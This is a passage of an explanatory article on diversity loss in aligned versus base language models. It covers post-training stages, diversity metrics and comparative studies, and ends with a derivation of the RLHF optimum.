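# Creativity and diversity loss in aligned versus base language models

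## Base models, aligned models and how diversity is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text, a phase called pretraining. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained as an assistant. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers usually call the result an aligned model, though "aligned" here means only that the model has been post-trained, not that its values are good.

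Aligned models are much easier to use than base models, but their stories often resemble one another more than their base models' stories do. One part of post-training rewards doing what the user asked, and another rewards refusing or softening harmful content. The loss of variety could come from either part, or from something they have in common. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what data goes into each stage of training and what researchers count when they report a loss of diversity.

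### From base model to aligned model

The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every training stage. The family includes a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model tuned for everyday chat.

Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic PDFs and other sources. This stage trains the model only to assign a high probability to the token that actually came next. The team then continued training on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 billion tokens meant to help with long documents. They deliberately included some instruction data in the 100 billion tokens, so even the base model has seen examples of how an assistant behaves.

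The next stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give, raising the probability of each token in those answers. For a story prompt, SFT treats the story in the data as the target, even though many other good stories could answer the prompt. The team started this stage from a sibling model, Think, which had already gone through SFT on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning. The Instruct model's SFT set held about 2.15 million prompts, covering user conversations, mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, tool use, safety and other areas. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

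Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the preference model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO on about 260,000 prompts. For many pairs, they took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The preferences in this data therefore mostly reflect what a larger model would write or what a language model judged better, with little direct input from people.

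The contrast between the two answers matters. A development version of Think had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it to 72.9.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, code has to pass tests, and an answer has to follow checkable instructions such as a word limit. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in the Instruct model's set were general chat, which has no such check, so a language model graded those answers between 0 and 1. Some of this material is close to fiction. When the team prepared chat prompts for Think, role-play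 was so common that one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in 57,819 samples, and they capped each character at ten. The language model's grades can therefore shape imaginative writing during RLVR.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of pretrained and post-trained models, lists Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage. The Olmo team also made an RL-Zero line, which applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. So a drop in diversity "at DPO" in one model family doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in another.

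### Helpfulness data and harmlessness data

Each of these stages can serve either helpfulness or harmlessness, depending on the data. For example, SFT on good cooking advice is helpfulness tuning, while SFT on polite refusals is harmlessness training. Helpfulness data train the model to do what the user asked, and to do it well. Harmlessness data train it to refuse, soften or avoid content that someone has judged harmful. If harmlessness data also change the answers to harmless prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, that effect is called a spillover.

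The clearest separation of helpfulness from harmlessness comes from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the company collected a preference dataset for each, using two versions of the same interface. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or for help with a text task, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply, which training then treated as the worse of the two. Anthropic largely let the workers decide by intuition what counted as helpful or harmful. A first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added almost only helpfulness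 data, bringing the totals to about 118,000 and 44,000.

Workers continued each helpfulness conversation from the reply they preferred, so these conversations moved toward better replies, while harmlessness conversations moved toward worse ones. Bai and colleagues thought this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply in both cases.

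They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a request for burglary tips, for example, is one that a harmlessness rater would mark down. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful output. However, preference models trained on both datasets favoured helpful replies in ordinary conversations and polite refusals in dangerous ones, and larger preference models were less affected by the proportions of the two datasets.

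Given that result, a developer who wants one usable assistant has good reason to mix the data, and most later recipes do. In Olmo 3 Instruct, three safety sets supplied 110,295 of the 2,152,112 SFT prompts (about 5 per cent) and 26,671 of the 259,922 DPO prompts (about 10 per cent). The reinforcement-learning set had no safety category. Comparing the base model with the finished one therefore measures the combined effect of everything in the mixture.

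Ettinger and colleagues came close to separating the effects of different kinds of SFT data. While choosing the SFT mixture, they trained trial models on a base mix of 100,000 examples, alone and with extra data from one category at a time. Adding safety data lowered the average benchmark score from 29.0 to 27.0, with the largest fall in programming. But the benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following, not diversity.

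### Diversity, originality and quality

If a model answers the prompt "Write a very short story about a lighthouse keeper" four times, and in each story an old man finds a letter in a bottle and forgives his brother, the stories may be of high quality but have almost no diversity. A story about a dispute over the keeper's overtime claim would have some originality, because few readers would expect it. But if the model told that story all four times, each text would be original and the set would still have almost no diversity. Four strings of random words would have high diversity but no quality.

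Diversity is a property of a set of texts. Originality is how far a single text departs from existing texts or from what readers expect, and quality is how well the text does its job. Most studies of aligned models measure diversity, sometimes alongside a quality score. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) treats the capacity for diverse output as necessary but not sufficient for creativity, which seems the right way to interpret diversity scores.

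Measured diversity also depends on which answers are compared. One method is to score the diversity of many answers to the same prompt, then average the scores over prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used this method in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, with 16 answers per prompt and, for most tasks, 500 prompts. Another method is to compare single answers to many different prompts. A model might write four quite different stories about a lighthouse, yet end these, its divorce stories and its dragon stories with the same reconciliation. It would keep much of its variety within each prompt but lose some across prompts. The loss across prompts is easy to overlook because it doesn't show in the answers to any single prompt.

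### The measures

The oldest of the common measures is lexical, which is to say that it counts words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set divided by the total number. Long answers score lower almost automatically, since common words keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) replace the total with the number of different n-grams one would expect from random draws:

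$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Here *U* is the number of different n-grams, *T* the total number and *V* the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a thousand draws should give about 990 different items and 50,000 draws about 31,600, so the denominator grows more slowly than the text. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n-grams of one to five tokens. The formula assumes that every item is equally likely, which is far from true of real words, and length probably still affects the result somewhat. Khoriaty and colleagues controlled for length more crudely by cutting all responses to a prompt to the same number of bytes, which meant dropping 111 of their 300 prompts as too short.

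Neither distinct-n nor EAD can tell a new story from an old one in new words. Semantic measures try to. They rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure that most papers label SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT family of networks, is the mean distance between all pairs among *K* outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

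The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, so a diversity score near 0 means that all the outputs have nearly the same meaning.

Khoriaty and colleagues report how well these scores match human judgement on McDiv, a benchmark in which crowdworkers wrote sets of five responses with either high or low diversity of content. A threshold on the embedding score sorted the sets correctly in 83 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the task, compared with about 74 per cent for a threshold on distinct-n. On a subset where a worker's low-diversity set consisted of five paraphrases of one text, distinct-n was correct in 51 per cent of cases, which is about chance, and embeddings in 76 to 85 per cent. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the finished Think model on story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding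 distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a study using only one of these measures would have reported either a large gain or a large loss in diversity.

Embedding distances may depend strongly on topic and only weakly on voice, structure or jokes, which are much of what makes two stories different to a reader. Averaging the distances also compresses the upper end of the scale, so each doubling of the real variety raises the score by less. In a large set split evenly between two unrelated kinds of story, the mean distance is about 0.5. With four kinds it is about 0.75, and with eight about 0.88.

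Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure without this defect. They borrowed it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. One fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair of outputs, 1 for identical and 0 for wholly different, divides it by the number of outputs *n*, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the result. Eigenvalues in this setting are shares that add up to 1, and each group of identical outputs contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the set. The score is

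$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Let three of four lighthouse stories be identical and the fourth wholly different. The similarity table is then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and after division by 4 its eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The sum in the formula comes to 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.562, and exp(0.562) is about 1.75. The set holds 1.75 effective stories. That is fewer than two because the fourth story turns up only a quarter of the time.

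The scores diverge on other sets of four stories. The figures below assume that each story has 100 words, none repeated, that different stories share no words, and that the embeddings capture meaning perfectly.

| Set of four stories | Distinct-1 | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
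| One story in four complete rewordings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four wholly different | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The Vendi score runs from 1 to *n*, the number of outputs, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, also notes, so scores from 16 outputs and from 4 are not directly comparable. The score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from the same embeddings as their mean distance, and they point out that agreement between the two is therefore expected and confirms little. The score also does not measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using a quality metric alongside it.

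Token entropy starts from the model's probabilities and needs no comparison of finished texts. At each point in a text the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

where *p(w)* is the probability of token *w*, and researchers average it over positions. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit; a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47. Low entropy means that the model has nearly settled on what comes next. The figure requires access to the probabilities, which commercial developers may not provide, and it relates loosely to variety in content. A model can hesitate between "sea" and "ocean" in every line of the same plot. It can also hesitate once, over the opening word, and then write one of two unrelated stories with near certainty.

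Random tokens are the hardest text to predict, so noise can inflate any measure of this type. Khoriaty and colleagues try to correct for this in their measure, Decan. They show a base model several responses in a row and record how surprising the last one still is, in bits per byte. If the responses repeat one another, little surprise remains. They then multiply the result by a coherence term, which shrinks when the individual responses are implausible. This worked as intended with the small model GPT-2 as scorer, where pure noise scored 0.04 and coherent text of several kinds scored 0.26. With the larger Qwen2.5-3B, however, scrambled text of several kinds (0.29) outscored coherent text (0.19), so the coherence term is only a partial safeguard.

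Karouzos and colleagues add a logical measure of diversity based on natural language inference (NLI). For each pair of outputs, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other, and the probability that it contradicts the other is subtracted. The diversity score is 1 minus the average of these differences. Outputs that entail each other score 0, unrelated outputs score 1, and contradictory outputs score more than 1. A high score may reflect real differences of viewpoint or incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

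### Sampling temperature and chat templates

Two settings outside the model's weights affect all these numbers. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate words have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, then at 0.6 they have 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.33 bits. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word. Many studies also set a "top-p" limit. At 0.95, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent and discards the rest.

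Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Khoriaty and colleagues used 1.0 for both settings. Using the same settings for every model makes comparisons within a study fair in one sense, but absolute scores from the two studies are not comparable. Temperature affects lexical scores especially strongly. On one task in a benchmark whose labels are temperatures, distinct-n had a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.75 for the embedding score. Khoriaty and colleagues caution that such a correlation is close to mechanical and is poor evidence about creativity.

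A chat template is a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Aligned models are trained to respond to prompts in this format, whereas a base model usually receives the bare prompt. Given only "Write a very short story about a lighthouse keeper", a base model may well continue with a second writing exercise or a forum comment, and this off-task text can raise a diversity score. In their test of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute, Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model raw prompts and each later checkpoint its own template, so both the format and the weights changed. The change in format may have affected diversity, since earlier work by Longfei Yun and colleagues, which Karouzos and colleagues cite, attributes some diversity loss to the template itself.

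## What direct comparisons of base and aligned models have found

Several studies have given a base model and its aligned version the same task and compared how varied their outputs were. Most report less variety from the aligned model, on tasks ranging from inventing customers to playing rock-paper-scissors. But few of the tasks involve writing fiction, and two of the studies ended up with no usable base model to compare.

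### Personas and biographies from Llama 2

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early example, compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2, both now long out of date. Mohammadi sampled them at a temperature of 1.0 and defined creativity as syntactic diversity (variety in wording and sentence structure) and semantic diversity, but did not measure quality.

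In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers, giving each a name, age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and Myers-Briggs personality type. It also wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 personality types. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, most often 32, and covered six types. Nearly all of them were women, and many were called Emily or Samantha. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the base model's reviews ranged from −0.75 to 0.97, while almost all of the chat model's scored close to 1. The base model's customers were also skewed by gender, with men making up about 80 per cent.

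In the second experiment, Mohammadi collected 200 continuations of the words "Grace Hopper was" (Hopper was a pioneer of computer programming) and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. The base model's outputs were scattered, while the chat model's fell into four groups, including a biographical sketch, an account of her early life and career, and a numbered list of interesting facts. The average similarity between two outputs was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. These scores come from TF-IDF, a method that represents a text by the words in it and gives rare words more weight. They therefore measure shared vocabulary, although Mohammadi presents them as semantic similarity.

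Some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes. One sample has Hopper graduating from "the University of New York", when she went to Vassar. The chat model made errors too, and one of its typical answers has her born in November instead of December. But on a factual prompt, a model that invents more will look more diverse, and the experiment doesn't correct for that.

For the third experiment, Mohammadi had each model write 100 continuations of a sentence about Steve, the CEO of a startup, and computed the entropy of the five most likely tokens at each step. The base model averaged 1.48 bits and the chat model 0.96, out of a maximum of 2.32 if all five tokens were equally likely. In this experiment and the Grace Hopper one, both models continued raw text without a chat template, so the template can't explain the differences. It might explain part of the difference in the persona experiment,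 where Mohammadi used it.

The paper's best-known idea is that the chat model has "attractor states", a term from dynamical systems for states that a system returns to after a small disturbance. To test this, Mohammadi cut off one of the chat model's standard biographies early in the second sentence and changed "She was" to "She was not". The model's next few tokens had unusually low probabilities, as though no continuation fitted well. Then the probabilities rose again and the text returned to one of the usual biographies.

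This demonstration is interesting but limited. It uses only one kind of disturbance, and Mohammadi doesn't report how often the model recovered. The disturbance was also easy to recover from, because the standard biography can follow naturally from "She was not only a mathematician". Mohammadi adds that the base model showed no similar attractors even at low temperatures, which would suggest a difference in kind between the two models, but gives no figures for this either.

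The paper's subtitle is *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*, but none of its experiments isolates the effect of debiasing. Meta first trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, then, as Mohammadi explains, with a reward that combined a helpfulness score and a safety score. The chat model's cheerful, interchangeable coffee-machine reviews could come from training against offensive content, or equally from raters who liked long, enthusiastic answers, since its reviews were about four times as long as the base model's. Mohammadi's results show that some part of the training that separates the two models reduced variety, but they don't identify which part.

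### Numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used a stronger design. They compared one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with four aligned versions of it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe: SFT, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning.

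Most of their tasks have a known correct distribution of answers. When the prompt asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, each number should come up one time in eleven. More variety is therefore better up to a definite point, which stories rarely have, and the tests can use ordinary statistics.

West and Potts collected 1,500 random numbers from each model. The base models' answers deviated from a uniform distribution, with 7 the most common, but the aligned models' answers deviated roughly ten times as much or more. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, and post-training seems to have amplified this bias, since the base models already had it. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its smaller counterpart.

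When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the three Tulu models with 70 billion parameters used the numbers more evenly overall than their base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats, as people tend to do. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The most common number of repeats was three for both base models and zero for every aligned model. A test that looked only at how often each number appeared would therefore have rated the larger Tulu models as more random than their base model, even though their sequences were less random.

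West and Potts tested the models in games where predictable players tend to lose. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent each round looked up the probabilities the model assigned to its next move and played the counter to the most likely one. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and the opponent searched the one the model was most likely to choose. The table gives each model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

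| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

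The base model did best in all four columns, and the SFT model came second in three of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the base models gave their most likely move a probability of around 0.5, whereas perfect play gives each move a probability of one third. Aligned models sometimes gave their most likely move a probability much closer to 1, especially after a win or a tie.

Poetry is the only creative writing in the study. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five poems per model and had crowdworkers compare them in pairs. Workers chose the more original poem in some comparisons, the more pleasant one in others and the one they preferred in the rest. Each topic had a separate contest for each of these three criteria, which made 12 contests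 of 15 poems each and 720 comparisons. A model won a contest if it wrote the winning poem.

| | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original poem | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant poem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred poem | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The winning poems became more pleasant and less original from the base model to the aligned ones. Human preference correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). West and Potts suggest that this is why alignment produces pleasant poems, since the training often optimizes for human preference.

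The loss of variety is easy to see in the poems. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", and four of the full Tulu model's begin with "In". The coffee poem judged most original came from the base model and opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". The winner on sleep, "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", reads like a pastiche of Romantic verse. The crowdworkers were judging originality against the other 14 poems, so a poem could win by being unlike the "Softly" poems even if it resembled existing poetry.

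Four topics is a small sample. If the three models were equally good, one of them would win all four originality contests about one time in 27, so that result is probably not luck. But the base model would win none of the four pleasantness contests about one time in five, so that result is considerably weaker evidence. West and Potts also judged models by their best poems, reasoning that people judge art this way, so the contests provide little evidence about the average poem. The base model's prompts were also worded slightly differently, because base models often need an instruction framed as part of a longer text.

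### Simulated populations

Social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. This requires simulated people who differ from one another in a stable way. If each of them answers at random, the answers will vary a lot, but the population won't contain different points of view.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to measure this. In one task, a model named the colour it most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". It answered twice for each of 150 simulated people. For each word *w*, Murthy and colleagues compared how far apart one person's two colours were with how far apart different people's colours were:

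$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here *S* is the set of simulated people and Δ*E* is the perceived distance between two colours. If everyone shares one vague idea of the colour of obligation, one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do, and *d* is near 0. If each person has a firm but different idea, answers differ much more between people than within one person, and *d* is high. Human participants in an earlier experiment scored 15.82.

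No model came near that figure. In a regression across models, alignment lowered the score by a further 0.495. This effect was statistically significant but small compared with the gap between any model and people.

The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the probability for simulated people by 0.079 on average, and only a few non-aligned models reached the human level. The Gemma models were an exception, as the aligned model was at least as diverse as its non-aligned partner under some temperature settings.

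Murthy and colleagues' comparison of "aligned" and "non-aligned" models mostly tests what preference tuning does to models that already follow instructions. Four of their five "non-aligned" models had already gone through instruction tuning, and one of those, OpenChat, had also gone through a form of reinforcement learning. They dropped the only true base model, Llama-2, because at least 70 per cent of its answers were invalid, so their results don't compare base models with aligned ones.

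Even that test doesn't fully isolate the effect of preference tuning. Starling, one of the aligned models, was trained from OpenChat, its non-aligned partner. But Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, for example, are separate fine-tunings of the same base model, so they differ in other ways too.

### Novelty against text on the web

The comparisons so far measure how much a model's outputs differ from one another, apart from the poetry contests. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, looked at originality instead, by checking how much of a text already exists on the web. They first define the uniqueness of a text at a length of *L* words. It is the share of the text's words that don't belong to any run of *L* or more words found in a very large web collection. If 40 words of a 100-word passage fall inside such runs of five words or more, the passage's uniqueness at length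 5 is 0.6. Their Creativity Index adds these values up over a range of lengths:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \ge L} \text{uniq}(x, n)$$

Lu and colleagues compared base models from the GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo families with their aligned counterparts. Each model continued a novel for a few paragraphs from an opening sentence taken from a published book. They scored the results with the Creativity Index, which is higher when less of a text matches existing text on the web. Aligned models scored 30.1 per cent lower on average when only exact matches counted, and 8.9 per cent lower when close paraphrases counted as well. They suggest that aligned models have learned a style people like, which made their wording more standard than their content.

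In the same study, professional writers scored 52.2 per cent higher than aligned models on novel passages when only exact matches were counted. A fall of 30.1 per cent means that the base models had scored about 43 per cent higher than their aligned versions, so post-training would account for most of the gap between aligned models and professional writers. When paraphrases were also counted, the writers scored 102.5 per cent higher than aligned models and the base models only about 10 per cent higher, so nearly all of the gap existed before post-training. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from five aligned models and the before-and-after figures from three model families. Still, it suggests that alignment accounts for much of the models' shortfall in new phrasing but little of their shortfall in new content.

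The index doesn't measure quality, so nonsense from a base model would score well. Scores for ChatGPT and other models trained partly on private data may also be too high, because text copied from outside the web collection counts as new.

### Short stories from ten recent models

The newest and largest of these studies, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on request. For each prompt, the study paired popular human stories of 200 to 300 words that were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have read the other's. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. Four were large models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three were open models of about 30 billion parameters, and three were checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct,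 taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

Thennal and Hatzel have a judge read a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and pick the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. Similarity covers theme, events and outcome, but not style, names or setting. Self-similarity is how often the judge picks the candidate by the reference's own author when the other candidate is by a different author. If stories by one author were no more alike than stories by different authors, self-similarity would be 50 per cent.

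Human annotators judged 100 of these triplets, and two annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time. An automated method was used for the full set of 53,240. GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and the method compared embeddings of the summaries. It agreed with the human annotators 82 per cent of the time.

Self-similarity was mostly between 80 and 90 per cent for the larger models, though Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9. For people it was 30.8 per cent. A figure below 50 means that a human story usually resembled a model's story more than another human's. Thennal D K and Hatzel take this as a sign that models write something like an average story, moderately similar to many human stories, while human stories differ widely from one another.

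Models resemble one another in a way that unrelated people don't. When the reference came from a model, the judge picked the human candidate only 9.2 to 16.8 per cent of the time, even though the other candidate often came from a different company's model. This partly answers the objection that the human stories come from many people while each model is a single author, and that two stories by the same person might also be alike.

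The 30.8 per cent figure also depends on which models are included. In separate comparisons with a GPT-5 judge, counting only its most confident choices, human self-similarity was 6.8 per cent against the large models, 21.6 against the mid-sized ones and 50.0 against the Olmo checkpoints. Small models wrote stories that were less like human ones, so a human reference was no closer to them than to another person's story. Because self-similarity is relative to a particular group of authors, it can't be compared with scores from other studies.

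Thennal and Hatzel meant to include the Olmo 3 base model but left it out because in early trials it didn't write coherent stories and kept missing the word limit. This was reasonable, since incoherent stories would probably have looked unlike everything else and been mistaken for diversity. But without a base model, the study can't show a difference between base and aligned models. The contrast between 30.8 and 80 to 90 per cent is between people and aligned models. People can't stand in for a base model here, because a base model that could write coherent stories might also have converged on a few plots.

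Thennal and Hatzel come closest to comparing base and aligned models when they compare the three Olmo checkpoints. The SFT checkpoint had the lowest self-similarity of any model, at 62.6 per cent, and the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints were more uniform. This fits the idea that preference tuning narrows a model's stories, but it doesn't show how much variety the model had already lost during SFT. Thennal and Hatzel also note that studies disagree about post-training, with some finding that it raises diversity or novelty.

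### Whether prompts and sampling settings bring the variety back

Several of these studies tested whether raising the temperature restores the diversity lost in alignment, and it mostly did not. This suggests that alignment does more than make a model more confident, which is the effect of lowering the temperature.

West and Potts raised the temperature of each 8-billion-parameter aligned model until its first token had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The aligned models' random numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. Murthy and colleagues also tried temperatures up to 2.0, which mainly produced more invalid answers. Putting an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia before the question increased diversity more than raising the temperature did, and more than telling the model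 to be a particular person with a given age, home town and job. None of these changes brought the models to human levels of diversity overall.

For stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel ran the Olmo checkpoints at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. As the temperature rose, the SFT checkpoint's self-similarity fell from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent, while the scores of the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints hardly changed. Changing the top-p limit had no consistent effect on any checkpoint. These figures come from a third automated judge, a small model that agreed with human annotators 77 per cent of the time. The test doesn't show how temperatures above 1.0 would affect a preference-tuned model's plots, though the random-number results suggest they would not add much variety.

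Asking models for more varied or original writing has also had limited success. Thennal and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to one another, but they usually remained closer to one another than to other models' stories. Stories by different models also remained much closer to each other than to human stories. Lu and colleagues tried ten prompts that urged ChatGPT to be bold, original or surprising, and found no significant change in the Creativity Index.

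So the base and aligned models seem to differ more in which outputs they have a realistic chance of producing than in how strongly they favor some of those outputs over others. This makes it more interesting to know which part of post-training causes the difference.

### Mixed training in every comparison

None of these studies can separate the effects of helpfulness tuning from those of harmlessness training. Each one compares finished models or checkpoints from ready-made recipes, which, like Olmo 3's, usually mix the two. Comparisons that start from a base model therefore measure the combined effect. West and Potts compared the most recipes, but they tested each one only as a whole. Comparisons between two later stages, such as those of the Olmo checkpoints, have the same limitation because each stage's data is also a mixture.

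The tasks offer at most a hint about whether harmlessness training reduces diversity. Choosing a number from 0 to 10 is harmless, so harmlessness training could affect it only as a side effect. Murthy and colleagues found that their models did not show the extra diversity that people show about politicians, and speculated that politics is a special target of alignment. They didn't test this, which would have required two models with the same helpfulness tuning, only one of which had also gone through harmlessness training. No study described here has such a pair.

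## The view that preference tuning in general narrows a model's range

One explanation for the loss of variety is that preference tuning itself causes it, whether the raters judge helpfulness, harmlessness or something else. Preference tuning raises the probability of answers that score well. If a few answers score slightly better than the rest, a well-trained model may give those few nearly every time.

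### What preference tuning aims for

RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for drifting away from the model it started as. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write this goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, *r* the reward, π the model being trained and π_ref the reference model it started as. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under π_ref. β sets the weight given to this divergence.

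The best possible π has an exact formula. Putting both terms under one average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

Dividing π_ref·exp(*r*/β) by its sum over all answers, *Z*, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The right-hand side then equals −β KL(π‖π*) + β log *Z*. The second term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*:

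$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

Zhang and colleagues take this result from Rafailov and colleagues, who built DPO on it. DPO therefore aims at the same optimum as RLHF.

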